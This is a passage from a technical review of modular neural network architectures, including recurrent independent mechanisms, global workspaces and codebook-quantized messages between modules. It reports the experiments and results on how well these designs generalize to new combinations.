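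On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mittal and colleagues trained models on 16×16 images and tested them on 32×32 images. RIMs scored 40.1% and a plain LSTM 32.2%. But a two-layer LSTM with attention and feedback, which has no modules, scored 43.0%, so other changes to the LSTM can help at least as much as RIMs do. BRIMs scored 52.2%, so modules did help when combined with attention and feedback.

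Wang and colleagues built a network in which each module chooses among several transformed versions of the input. With five of six modules active, it scored 59.6% on 24×24 digits. It scored 54.0% with all six active, 50.4% with five chosen at random, and 35.8% without the transformed inputs. In this network, sparse activation added about six points, and giving modules different inputs added about 24. Wang and colleagues list the same digit results for RIMs as the 2019 paper, so their table is not an independent check of the original numbers.

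### More balls, new distractors and noise

The bouncing-balls videos show balls of different sizes and masses colliding with one another and the walls. A network receives 15 true frames, then continues from its own predictions. Besides the test with extra balls, Goyal and colleagues trained on six to eight balls and tested on four, and also hid part of the scene behind an invisible "curtain". In their plots, RIMs made smaller errors than LSTMs in every case, and enlarging the LSTM from 256 to 512 units did not substantially change the gap.

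Wang and colleagues had no published code for this task, so they wrote their own version, with five modules, two of them active. This makes their results closer to a replication. They measured the average pixel error over ten predicted frames and took the best of five runs. After training on four balls, RIMs had lower error than the LSTM both on four balls (32.4 against 39.2) and on six to eight (57.1 against 72.8). After training on six to eight balls, the LSTM had lower error than RIMs on six to eight (28.8 against 32.6) but higher error on four (54.5 against 44.3). The second comparison supports the original claim, because there the LSTM fell behind only when the number of balls differed from training.

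RIMs still did much worse with more balls than they were trained on. On six to eight balls, RIMs trained on four had an error of 57.1, compared with 32.6 for RIMs trained on six to eight. RIMs had a lower error than the LSTM on four balls, and their error rose by 76% in the larger scenes, compared with 85% for the LSTM.

Five modules cannot track seven balls by following one ball each. Goyal and colleagues looked for a link between modules and balls by giving each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the image. Early in training, the active modules were mostly those whose strips contained balls. Later this correlation weakened while the predictions improved. The researchers suggest that predictable motion does not require constant attention.

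In the object-picking task, an agent that sees only a few squares ahead must fetch a particular object. RIMs performed perfectly when the distractors were familiar, while an LSTM performed poorly. RIMs were no longer perfect with unseen distractors, but they still did much better than the LSTM.

The clearest evidence for sparse activation comes from networks that learned to control a simulated runner, the half-cheetah, by imitating an expert. Goyal and colleagues then added noise to the runner's joints. With three of six modules active, the average reward fell from 5,300 to 3,800. With all six active, it fell from 5,500 to 2,700, almost as far as the LSTM's fall from 5,400 to 2,500. Without input attention, it fell from 5,400 to 3,200. The networks with three and six active modules were otherwise similar, and the sparser one lost about half as much reward. However, coping with noise is very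 different from generalizing to new combinations.

In the Atari experiments, Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a standard reinforcement learning agent with RIMs. The average score was higher with RIMs in 35 of the 41 games in their table, lower in five and equal in one. Some differences were large, with the score rising from 26,320 to 230,324 in Demon Attack and falling from 13,000 to 1,800 in Kangaroo. Removing input attention reduced the scores substantially, though they stayed above the LSTM's. The agents played the games they had trained on, so the scores measure how well they learned those games.

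A preliminary experiment moved agents between games. Training on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest helped RIMs in nine of twelve other games and hurt them in three, while it helped the LSTM in only three. This test changes almost everything at once, including the graphics, rules and goals, so it cannot isolate the ability to recombine familiar parts.

### Can the modules be recombined?

A more direct test of reuse would run a module without the modules it usually works with. Goyal and colleagues silenced one module at a time in networks that predicted videos of moving digits. The remaining modules still worked reasonably well in networks with few modules active, but in networks with three of four active, the modules had come to depend on one another. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about the evidence. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, they write that the modules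 in RIMs became coupled and worked consistently only alongside the modules they had trained with.

Jarvis and colleagues also mathematically analysed the simpler case of linear networks trained on data in which some features combine freely and others identify single examples. Networks without modules never learned a fully systematic solution, although one existed. Modular networks learned one only when the division between modules perfectly separated the two kinds of feature. Activating a few modules at a time does not by itself provide that division.

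Another, more basic obstacle to swapping modules is that every RIM has its own dynamics. If two modules track two identical balls, each must learn the laws of motion separately. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Object Files and Schemata*, call such modules "not interchangeable". Their alternative, SCOFF, stores the state of each object in an *object file* and the rules of change in a shared set of *schemata*. Each schema is a set of recurrent weights. At every step, SCOFF applies all the schemata to each object file and keeps the update that best matches the object file's query. It can then use the same weights to update two balls in different positions.

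RIMs and SCOFF generalized better than an LSTM on an adding task. The networks were trained to add two or four marked numbers in a sequence of 50, then tested on up to ten numbers in a sequence of 200. With ten numbers, the mean error was 11.36 for the LSTM, 0.89 for RIMs and 0.05 for SCOFF. In a related test by Mittal and colleagues, BRIMs were trained only on sums of two numbers and did much worse. Their error with ten numbers was 11.9, compared with 9.2 for a random predictor that was given the count of numbers to add. The two tests also differ in length, but the contrast suggests that variety in the training data matters as well as architecture.

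SCOFF can also help when no modules communicate. In a maze experiment, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues trained it with a single object file on rooms of 6×6 squares and tested it on rooms of 10×10. SCOFF reached its goal in 82% of trials. A GRU, another standard recurrent unit, reached it in 56%, or 74% with as many parameters as SCOFF. A single object file has no others to communicate with, so this gain must come from switching between sets of weights.

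### Tighter limits and later use

Later designs changed other parts of RIMs. *S2RMs* (2020) gave each module a region of space and let nearby modules interact more freely. After training on scenes with three balls, S2RMs outperformed RIMs on scenes with other numbers of balls. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) kept both attention steps but trained the modules and the attention at different speeds. Other work replaced direct reading between modules with a shared workspace, or rounded the messages to entries in a codebook. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) built BRIMs into an agent that explores by predicting its surroundings.

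*Neural Production Systems* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) limits communication more tightly. Each object has a slot, and the network has a set of learned rules. A slot selects one rule and one other slot. The rule then computes a change from those two slots' states alone, whereas in RIMs every winning module reads at least a little from every module. The sequential version of Neural Production Systems changes one slot at a time, while the parallel version lets every slot choose a rule, including a null rule that leaves the slot unchanged.

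Didolkar and colleagues trained the sequential and parallel versions on scenes with four bouncing balls and tested them on scenes with six to eight. They scored how well the networks assigned pixels to balls, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sequential version fell from 0.85 to 0.36 and the parallel one from 0.78 to 0.20. An improved SCOFF, in which every slot interacts with every other, fell from 0.84 to 0.26. The sequential version, which has the tightest limit, did best on the larger scenes but still lost more than half its score. Each figure averages only two runs.

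With stacked blocks, the parallel version predicted better than the sequential one, the reverse of the result with balls. Each scene had three blocks, and the networks predicted their positions over 15 steps, as in training, or over 30. At 15 steps, the parallel version had an error of 1.25, the same as a network with all pairwise interactions, and the sequential version had 1.68. At 30 steps, the errors were 5.4 for the parallel version, 5.8 for the sequential one and 6.4 for the network with all interactions. Didolkar and colleagues attribute the difference between balls and blocks to how often the objects interact. Balls usually move alone, so the network can update one slot at a time, while stacked blocks constantly press on their neighbours, so several slots need updating at once.

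## Limiting shared memory: the global workspace in neural networks

RIMs and SCOFF let modules read directly from one another. A shared workspace replaces those direct links with a small common memory that all communication between modules passes through.

The design comes from global workspace theory, which Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) describe in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*. In this theory, specialist modules each process one kind of information, such as sight, sound or memory. They compete for access to a workspace whose fixed capacity is too small for all of them to use at once. Attention selects the winners, partly by how striking the stimulus is and partly by the current task. The workspace then broadcasts the winners' information to every specialist. Baars compares this to a theatre in which the specialists are both the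 actors and the audience.

Network designers borrowed specialists, competition, fixed capacity and broadcast from global workspace theory. Broadcast matters most for generalizing to new combinations. Goyal and colleagues argued in 2021 that modules that learn to communicate only in pairs may fail to coordinate in a new situation, whereas a common channel lets them all exchange knowledge. In their car example, there may be no module that can interpret an unfamiliar thud, but a signal that something new has happened can still reach every module.

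### Writing and reading

Let R be a matrix whose rows are the states of n modules, and M a matrix whose rows are the m slots of the workspace. At each time step of a recurrent network, or each layer of a transformer, the slots first collect information from the modules:

$$\tilde M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{M\tilde W^q\,(R\tilde W^e)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right)R\tilde W^v$$

The slots produce the queries, and the modules supply the keys and values. What a slot takes in therefore depends on what it already holds. A gate then mixes the new content with the old:

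$$M_t=I\odot\tanh(\tilde M)+F\odot M_{t-1}$$

The entries of I and F lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the modules' inputs and the previous memory. Finally, every module k reads from the slots m_j, including modules that wrote nothing:

$$h_k\leftarrow h_k+\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{kj}\,m_j\hat W^v,\qquad s_{kj}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_k\hat W^q\,(m_j\hat W^e)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_e}}\right)$$

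When Goyal and colleagues add the workspace to RIMs, only the modules that won the competition for the input can write to the workspace, and they write what they have just read from the input. Goyal and colleagues also add the slots' contents to R as extra rows.

The competition to write can be soft or hard. Suppose one slot gives four modules scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

1. With soft competition, the modules contribute with weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so all four write something.
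2. With top-k competition and k = 2, only the first two write, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
3. If the forget gate F is 0.9, the slot keeps 90% of its old content at each step. After ten steps, about 35% of the original content remains.

Even in the second case, the slot holds a blend, so a red circle can still produce an unfamiliar vector, as with ordinary attention. Several slots or attention heads could store colour and shape separately, but the equations do not require this.

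With n modules and m slots, writing to the workspace and reading from it takes 2nm comparisons, while pairwise attention takes n². For an image cut into 256 patches and a workspace of eight slots, that is 4,096 comparisons instead of 65,536. With six modules and four slots, it is 48 instead of 36. The workspace saves computation only when there are more than twice as many modules as slots.

The workspace can be larger than the modules' combined states. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, four modules with 40 numbers each shared two slots with 160 numbers each. The workspace therefore had room for 320 numbers, twice as many as the modules' states contained. That network restricted the route information could take much more than the number of bits.

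### Workspaces and similar designs

Other networks also pass information through a small set of vectors:

| Design | Route of the information | What persists to the next layer or step |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise attention | From every module to every module | Module states |
| Set Transformer | From modules to inducing points and back | Module states |
| Perceiver | From input positions to latent vectors | Latent vectors |
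| Shared workspace | From modules to slots and back | Module states and slots |

The Set Transformer is the closest to a shared workspace. Its *inducing points* are trained vectors that query the modules, and the modules then query the result. But these vectors are the same for every input, and each layer discards the information it collected. In a shared workspace, the slots carry over from layer to layer, so earlier information influences what they collect next. In the Perceiver, a few latent vectors query the input repeatedly but send no messages back to the input positions, which have no states of their own to update.

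A slot can also combine information from three or more modules before any module reads it, whereas one round of pairwise attention compares only two modules at a time.

Some later designs add a workspace without restricting the existing direct links. In *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers* (2026), each word position reads from a set of slots, and ordinary self-attention then connects the positions. The network repeats this for four rounds and rebuilds the workspace in each one.

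### How many slots?

The most direct test of capacity varied the number of slots. Goyal and colleagues replaced the pairwise communication in SCOFF with a workspace and trained the network to predict videos of bouncing balls. They scored how well it kept the balls in separate object files, again with 1 as a perfect score.

| Slots | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
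| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The network did best with five to eight slots. Goyal and colleagues cite the decline at ten slots as support for limited bandwidth, but the network with two slots, the tightest limit, did worse than the one with no workspace. The theory doesn't predict the best number of slots, so a designer has to find it by trial for each task. The same paper uses two slots for generating digits and eight for tracking objects.

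The fall from 0.891 to 0.351 is also steeper than we would expect from capacity alone, since going from eight slots to ten adds only a quarter. Training difficulties may contribute. The baseline may also be weak, since the improved SCOFF that Didolkar and colleagues tested scored 0.84 on four balls, though the two setups may differ.

### Images, videos and games

The other experiments in the 2021 paper mostly compare a workspace with pairwise attention on test data of the same kind as the training data.

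| Test | Result with a workspace | Shift between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting equilateral triangles | Faster learning, higher accuracy | None |
| CATER object tracking | 71.33% against 70.83% | None |
| Sort-of-CLEVR questions | Faster learning, higher accuracy | None |
| Generating rows of digits | Loss of 0.000042 against 0.000050 | None |
| Predicting words in Wikipedia articles | Better predictions | None |
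| Bouncing balls, 35 predicted frames | Lower error | Longer predictions |
| Atari games | Median score ratios of 1.13 and 1.11 | Different games, after further training |

In the triangle task, the network must decide whether three clusters of points form an equilateral triangle. Most of the 256 image patches are empty, so a network that attends to only a few should do well. The transformer with a workspace learned faster than the ordinary one and ended with higher accuracy.

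CATER consists of videos in which objects move around a six-by-six grid and sometimes cover one another. The network has to predict which cell a target object ends up in. The workspace scored 71.33 ± 0.34% with soft competition and 71.07 ± 0.04% with top-k competition, while the ordinary transformer scored 70.83 ± 0.44%. A transformer with separate weights for each layer, and therefore more parameters, scored 70.17%, and the Set Transformer scored 65.3%. The half-point gain of soft competition over the ordinary transformer is about as large as the spreads, so it could be chance. The transformer received only ten inputs per video, so a workspace with eight slots hardly restricted communication.

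Sort-of-CLEVR is a dataset of questions about 75×75-pixel pictures. Each picture contains six objects, which are squares or circles in six possible colours, and comes with 20 questions. Ten concern a single object, such as "What is the shape of the red object?". The other ten are relational and require a comparison, such as finding the shape of the object closest to the red one. The network receives the question as 11 bits, six of which give the colour, and picks one of a fixed set of answers. The workspace transformer learned faster and scored higher on both kinds of question. The experiment did not test generalization to new combinations, since it withheld none of the twelve colour-shape pairs, such as red circle, from training.

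Goyal and colleagues also used Sort-of-CLEVR for ablations. Resetting the workspace at every layer made learning much slower, which supports their claim that persistence matters. Applying pairwise attention twice per layer, which also lets information from several modules combine, reduced performance significantly. A network with both a workspace and pairwise attention did worse than one with only a workspace. This is the best evidence in the paper that removing direct links helps, because the combined network had all the channels of the workspace-only network. However, this comparison used familiar kinds of pictures and questions.

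In the digit task, the network drew rows of four handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Its modules were *TIMs*, which divide each position of a transformer into several mechanisms. With direct communication, one of the four modules was active for every pixel. With a workspace, one module mostly drew the digits, and two others covered different areas of the background. The modules did not each draw one digit, even though the digits were independent of one another. All the networks had between 1 million and 1.8 million parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference in loss. On Wikipedia text, TIMs did poorly without a workspace, better with one, and best when only two of the four modules could write to it.

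Two tests involve some distribution shift, though neither withholds a pairing of familiar values from training. In the bouncing-balls test, each network learned to predict the next frame, then saw ten true frames and predicted 35 more from its own output. A RIM network with a workspace beat plain RIMs and an LSTM, and its lead grew with the length of the prediction. In the Atari test, Goyal and colleagues reused the games from their earlier transfer experiment. They trained RIMs with and without a workspace on one game and then another, for 10 million steps each. Across the 36 pairs of games, the median ratio of the workspace version's score to the plain version's was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. They attribute this to better transfer and less forgetting, but a network that simply learned every game somewhat better would produce similar ratios.

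### Workspaces that connect images and text

VanRullen's group in Toulouse uses a workspace to connect networks that have already learned separate *modalities*, or kinds of input. Devillers and colleagues began with images and text. They froze a pretrained network for each and trained small encoders to map both into a workspace of about a dozen numbers, and decoders to map back. The modalities did not compete for access, because the team assumed that only one would use the workspace at a time.

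If e_v and e_t encode an image x and its description y, and d_v and d_t are the decoders, training can pursue four goals:

- **Translation:** d_t(e_v(x)) ≈ y, so an image produces its description, and vice versa.
- **Alignment:** e_v(x) ≈ e_t(y), so an image and its description have similar codes.
- **Demi-cycle:** d_v(e_v(x)) ≈ x, so an image survives encoding and decoding.
- **Full cycle:** d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) ≈ x, so an image survives translation into text and back.

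The first two goals need matched pairs of images and text, but the cycles do not. With all four goals, 5,000 matched pairs gave about the same translation quality as 30,000 pairs without the cycles. The training and test pictures each show one egg, triangle or diamond of random size, position, angle and colour, so no combination was held out for testing.

Devillers and colleagues did withhold one modality when training on a later task. They trained a classifier to find the odd one out among three images, then tested it on three descriptions. Only networks trained for alignment transferred well. The others lost much of their accuracy but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Every network had the same architecture and number of parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Nor does limited capacity, because the codes had the same dimensions in every network but became interchangeable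 only when training rewarded matching codes. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

Training on alignment alone gave worse results in other tests. When the networks matched pictures to averaged descriptions of each shape, the one trained with all four goals got 98.6% right, compared with 87.2% for one trained only on alignment. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 55.7% and 50.3%. The decoders probably force the workspace to keep details that could be lost with alignment alone.

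Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, applied the same test to agents. One agent had to move and turn a shape, and another had to drive a simulated robot to a table. Each learned from images or from a list of attributes such as position and colour, then had to act on the other kind of input without further training. Each task was tested with many and with few matched pairs for training the workspace, which made four settings. Agents with the full workspace did almost as well after the switch in all four. Without the cycle goals, or with alignment alone, transfer failed in every setting. A competing method that aligns two autoencoders succeeded in one.

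The agent in *Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) also learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the workspace so that the agent can train on predicted states. On the shape-moving task, the agent reached a set level of performance after about 20,000 steps in the environment. Dreamer, a standard agent with a world model, needed about 200,000, as did a version of Dreamer that used the same pretrained encoders without a workspace. These counts exclude the random observations used to pretrain the workspace. The workspace agent's final performance was slightly below Dreamer's.

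The workspace agent kept most of its performance when the researchers removed either the images or the attributes, while Dreamer's performance collapsed. But the researchers helped the workspace agent by setting the weight of the missing input to zero. Agents that join the two inputs into one long vector have no such weight to adjust.

### A familiar input in an unfamiliar role

Among the multimodal experiments, the one closest to a test of new combinations comes from Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*. Their workspace receives images, text and attributes together and combines their codes g_i with weights that add up to 1:

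$$z=\tanh\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\,g_i\Big)$$

They trained the workspace and several classifiers on clean data and froze them. They then added heavy noise to two of the three inputs and trained an attention mechanism to choose the weights. The attention mechanism had 4,544 parameters, while two competing systems trained end to end had 92,578 and 113,340.

One test kept a modality, such as the image, noisy throughout the attention mechanism's training, but during testing that modality could be the only clean one. The mechanism had trained on noisy images and on clean inputs from other modalities, but never on a clean image. Its accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, whereas the competing systems did much worse, even after the researchers retrained those systems' classifiers under the new conditions. The mechanism applies the same key weights to every modality, and alignment gives the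 modalities similar codes, so what it learns about clean text can carry over to clean images. However, the frozen workspace had already trained on clean images, so the combination was new only to the attention mechanism.

The mechanism also transferred from one classification task to others. The control in these tests was the same workspace with random weights, so the comparison shows how much a learned choice of inputs adds, but not how much the workspace itself adds. Measuring the workspace's contribution would require testing the same mechanism on unaligned encoders.

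### Chaining operations

A workspace can also hold an intermediate result while modules work on it in turn. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a network that adds two numbers and gives the last digit of the sum. One module writes the second number to the workspace, another adds one to whatever is there, and a third gives the answer. An LSTM router receives the first number and sets how far each module's gate opens at each step. To add 3 and 2, it should open the input module's gate once, the adding module's gate three times and then the output module's gate.

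The network was trained without some values of the first number. For example, after training on 1 to 7, it had to add 8 or 9. It outperformed an LSTM and a transformer, both with more parameters, in every condition except training on 1 to 7 and testing on 8. It also took longer to reach high confidence when the number to add was larger, as expected of a system that counts.

However, the researchers built the modules for this test by hand. The network already had a perfect rule for adding one and only had to learn how often to use it, while its competitors had to learn the arithmetic itself. The test didn't include a version with the same modules but no workspace, so the result mainly shows the value of having a correct reusable operation. The withheld numbers were also new values rather than new pairings of familiar ones. In a second version, the network learned its modules from images of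 digits and scored 90% on new images, but every number it had to add had appeared in training.

### Does the network use what it receives?

A network with a workspace can answer correctly without combining information from different modules. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this with a language model of 6.9 million parameters. One module has information about who holds each object, another has information about where each person is, and they can communicate only through the workspace. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both facts.

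Four such models answered 98% of these questions correctly on sets of objects, people and places kept out of training. With the workspace switched off, accuracy fell to between 21% and 27%. But a system that saw only the second module's facts could have reached 46% to 53%, so part of the fall comes from disrupting a model that had learned to depend on the workspace. The gain over a good system without communication is therefore about 50 points, rather than the roughly 75 points lost when the workspace is switched off.

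Even a large fall does not show what a message contains. The first module may send "Jeff", so that the second looks up where Jeff is, or it may somehow send the finished answer. He and Wu therefore moved a message from one story into another:

1. In the first story, Jeff holds the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital.
2. In the second story, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen.
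3. The researchers take the first module's message from the second story and insert it into the first.
4. If the receiver ignores the message, the answer is "room". If the message contains the finished answer, it is "kitchen". If the receiver looks up Bill in its own memory, it is "hospital".

The models gave the third kind of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. The transplanted message changed which fact the second module looked up, including in chains of facts absent from training. So the second module could use a familiar message with facts that had never accompanied that message. Marincat's transplanted messages failed a similar test. The difference may arise because part of each message in He and Wu's model is a weighted sum of word vectors, which gives the modules something close to a common vocabulary from the start.

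The architecture did not guarantee this behaviour. Using the same design but different data, He and Wu trained two models. Both answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. After a transplant, one model combined the message with its own facts in all 512 cases, and the other passed on a finished answer in 511. In a third design, one module could read all the facts and the output could read the workspace directly. That model barely used its broadcast. It answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly when the modules received nothing from the workspace, and inserting another story's broadcast changed none of its answers.

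Limiting what each module can see therefore prevents one way of bypassing the workspace. However, eight other models combined facts in 97% of cases even though one of their modules could have answered alone. He and Wu also tried a slot-based workspace like that of Goyal and colleagues, fixed equal weights in place of competition, and direct messages between modules. Transplanted messages had the same kind of effect in all three, so recombination in this task required neither a shared memory nor competition for access to it.

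## Limiting the vocabulary: messages chosen from a learned codebook

RIMs and the shared workspace restrict which modules communicate and by what route, but the vectors the modules exchange can take any value. Discrete-Valued Neural Communication (DVNC), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead keeps an existing network's connections and allows only messages built from a learned codebook. It uses *vector quantization*, which replaces a vector with the closest one on a list. Liu and colleagues took this technique from the VQ-VAE, a 2017 network that compresses images and sound into symbols.

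### From a vector to a string of symbols

Let h be a message of m numbers, and let e₁, …, e_L be the codebook vectors, each with m/G numbers. DVNC computes the discrete message q(h) in three steps:

1. Cut h into G segments s₁, …, s_G of equal length.
2. Replace each segment s_i with the codebook vector e_j for which the distance ‖s_i − e_j‖ is smallest.
3. Join the G chosen vectors in their original order.

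Suppose the message is (0.9, 0.2, −0.3, 1.1, 0.8, −0.1), with G = 3 segments. The codebook has L = 4 vectors: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), e₃ = (−1, 0) and e₄ = (0, −1).

| Segment | Nearest codebook vector | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | e₁ = (1, 0) | 0.05 |
| (−0.3, 1.1) | e₂ = (0, 1) | 0.10 |
| (0.8, −0.1) | e₁ = (1, 0) | 0.05 |

The receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), or the symbols 1, 2, 1. There are 4³ = 64 possible messages, so the capacity is 6 bits. The codebook stores only eight numbers, while a list of all 64 messages would need 384.

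Adding segments raises capacity much faster than adding codebook vectors. In a message with 15 segments, doubling the codebook from 30 to 60 vectors raises the capacity from 73.6 to 88.6 bits. Doubling the number of segments instead raises it to 147.2 bits.

Engineers call this cutting and rounding *product quantization*. Each segment usually has its own codebook, as *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes, but DVNC uses one codebook for all segments and all modules. Symbol 1 can therefore appear twice in the same message, as it does above, and the receiver has to tell the two apart by position. The cuts fall at fixed places in the vector, and nothing in the procedure assigns colour to one segment and shape to another.

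### Training through a rounding step

Rounding blocks the usual training signal. If the first segment changes from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.91, 0.2), the receiver still gets (1, 0), so the gradient of the task loss with respect to the sender's output is zero. DVNC gets around this with the *straight-through estimator*, which treats the rounding step as if it had changed nothing. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, write the trick as

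$$Z=h+\mathrm{sg}\big(q(h)-h\big)$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The receiver gets Z = q(h), while the derivative of Z with respect to h is 1. If a small increase in the first number of Z would raise the loss, the sender learns to lower the first number of h.

The copied gradient is correct for the rounded message, not for the one the sender produced. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, show that the resulting error is at most the distance between the two messages multiplied by the curvature of the loss. Training therefore works best when messages stay close to codebook vectors, and two extra terms in the loss pull them together:

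$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac1G\left(\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big\|\mathrm{sg}(s_i)-e_{o_i}\big\|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big\|s_i-\mathrm{sg}(e_{o_i})\big\|^2\right)$$

Here e_{o_i} is the codebook vector chosen for segment i. The first sum is the *codebook loss*, which moves the chosen vectors towards the segments. The second is the *commitment loss*, which moves the segments towards the chosen vectors. Liu and colleagues set β = 0.25, as in the VQ-VAE, so the commitment loss has a quarter of the codebook loss's weight. In the example, the squared distances add up to 0.20, so the codebook loss is 0.20/3 ≈ 0.067 and the weighted commitment loss is about 0.017.

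Each part of the network learns from different terms:

| Part | Task loss | Codebook loss | Commitment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Yes, through the copied gradient | No | Yes |
| Codebook | No | Yes | No |
| Receiver | Yes | No | No |

Each codebook vector moves towards the segments assigned to it and gets no direct signal from the task. In the example, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.1) were both assigned to e₁, so it moves towards their average, (0.85, 0.05). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes it from (1, 0) to about (0.98, 0.007). Lu and colleagues prove that if the sender stopped changing and the steps shrank at a suitable rate, the procedure would converge to a solution of k-means, a standard clustering method. Each codebook vector would then be the average of its assigned segments. Liu and colleagues also use k-means to set the initial codebook.

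The symbols therefore follow whatever clusters the messages form. Messages about red circles and red triangles get the same symbol if they form one cluster and different symbols if they form two, and neither extra term penalizes the second outcome. The task loss can push senders towards reusable clusters, but only if such clusters improve performance on the training examples.

### Where the rounding takes place

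Liu and colleagues applied DVNC to RIMs, transformers and graph neural networks. A *graph neural network* represents a scene as nodes joined by edges. Each node holds the state of one object, and a small network computes a vector for each edge from the states of the two objects it joins. Each node then updates its state using the sum of the vectors on its edges. In a scene with five objects, every node combines four edge vectors.

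In all three architectures, DVNC rounds the message after the network has combined the contributions of several senders:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{RIMs:}\quad & z_i\leftarrow \hat z_i+q(h_i)\\ \text{Transformer:}\quad & x_i\leftarrow x_i+q(a_i)\\ \text{Graph network:}\quad & \zeta_i\leftarrow \zeta_i+f\Big(\zeta_i,\,u_i,\,q\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\varepsilon_{ij}\Big)\Big)\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, ẑ_i is the state of module i after its recurrent update, and h_i is the information it receives from the other modules through attention. In the second, x_i is the state of a position, and a_i is the joined outputs of its attention heads. In the third, ζ_i is the state of a node, u_i is any action applied to its object, ε_ij is an edge vector, and f is a learned network.

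Rounding at this point can remove traces of irrelevant senders that attention has mixed in. In a small test with random vectors, Liu and colleagues found that rounding made a trained attention layer less sensitive to new distractors. Rounding also fixes each receiver's capacity at G·log₂ L bits per step, however many neighbours it has.

However, each symbol represents a sum of several senders' messages. A graph network trained on five objects learns symbols for sums of four edge vectors. With three objects, each sum has only two terms and may lie far from any sum in the training data. Rounding replaces it with a symbol learned in training, which may be the wrong one. Rounding each sender's contribution separately would give each sender its own vocabulary, but when Liu and colleagues did this with the edge vectors, results were worse and varied widely between runs.

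Much of each network stays continuous. A module's own state passes from step to step without rounding. In the transformers, DVNC applies rounding only in the last two layers, so positions have already exchanged unrestricted vectors in the earlier layers. The limit of G·log₂ L bits therefore applies to a single rounded message, not to all the information one position can get from another.

### Other ways to make a message discrete

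A network can also choose a symbol by scoring the options instead of measuring distances. *Gumbel-softmax* adds random noise g_j to the score ℓ_j of each symbol and computes the weights

$$y_j=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}$$

where the temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single choice. Suppose three symbols have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the second symbol wins this time, although the first has the highest score. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0, which is close to a discrete choice.

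These weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can reach every symbol, not just the winner. The noise also makes the network use symbols that it would otherwise not select. But a symbol that wins only because of the noise can go unused when the noise is switched off. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image generator DALL·E used most of its codebook during training with this method but only a small part of it afterwards. Liu and colleagues tried Gumbel-softmax in RIMs but chose nearest-vector rounding because it performed better.

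*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the learned codebook with rounding. The method, FSQ, squeezes each number of a short vector into a fixed range and rounds it to an integer. For three levels per number, it takes the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between −1 and 1, and rounds the result. The vector (0.4, −1.2, 2.0) becomes (0.38, −0.83, 0.96) and then (0, −1, 1), one of 3³ = 27 possible codes. Training still uses the straight-through estimator but doesn't need the codebook loss or the commitment loss.

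Mentzer and colleagues recommend at least five levels per number. A message of 32 numbers with five levels each would carry 74.3 bits, about the same as the DVNC example with L = 30 and G = 15. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, FSQ used all of them and vector quantization used 81%. Image quality was almost the same, at 4.53 for FSQ and 4.51 for vector quantization (lower is better). FSQ did better with larger codebooks. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses FSQ to give an agent a discrete set of skills.

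Fang, Mou and colleagues explain why a learned codebook should, in principle, be more accurate than FSQ at the same number of bits. Any grid that FSQ can produce is a possible set of segment codebooks, and any set of segment codebooks is a possible list of whole vectors. The best list of whole vectors therefore has an average rounding error no greater than that of the best FSQ grid or the best set of segment codebooks. Earlier comparisons often favoured FSQ because learned codebooks left many of their vectors unused. In Fang and colleagues' image experiments, which matched inputs and bit rates, recent learned codebooks had the lowest error.

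This kind of accuracy matters less for messages between modules. If a message about colour contains a trace of the shape, removing that trace counts as a rounding error, even though its removal may be what helps the receiver. Using one codebook for whole vectors is the most accurate option, but each symbol then stands for an entire message, as in a holistic code.

### Choosing a codebook for each input

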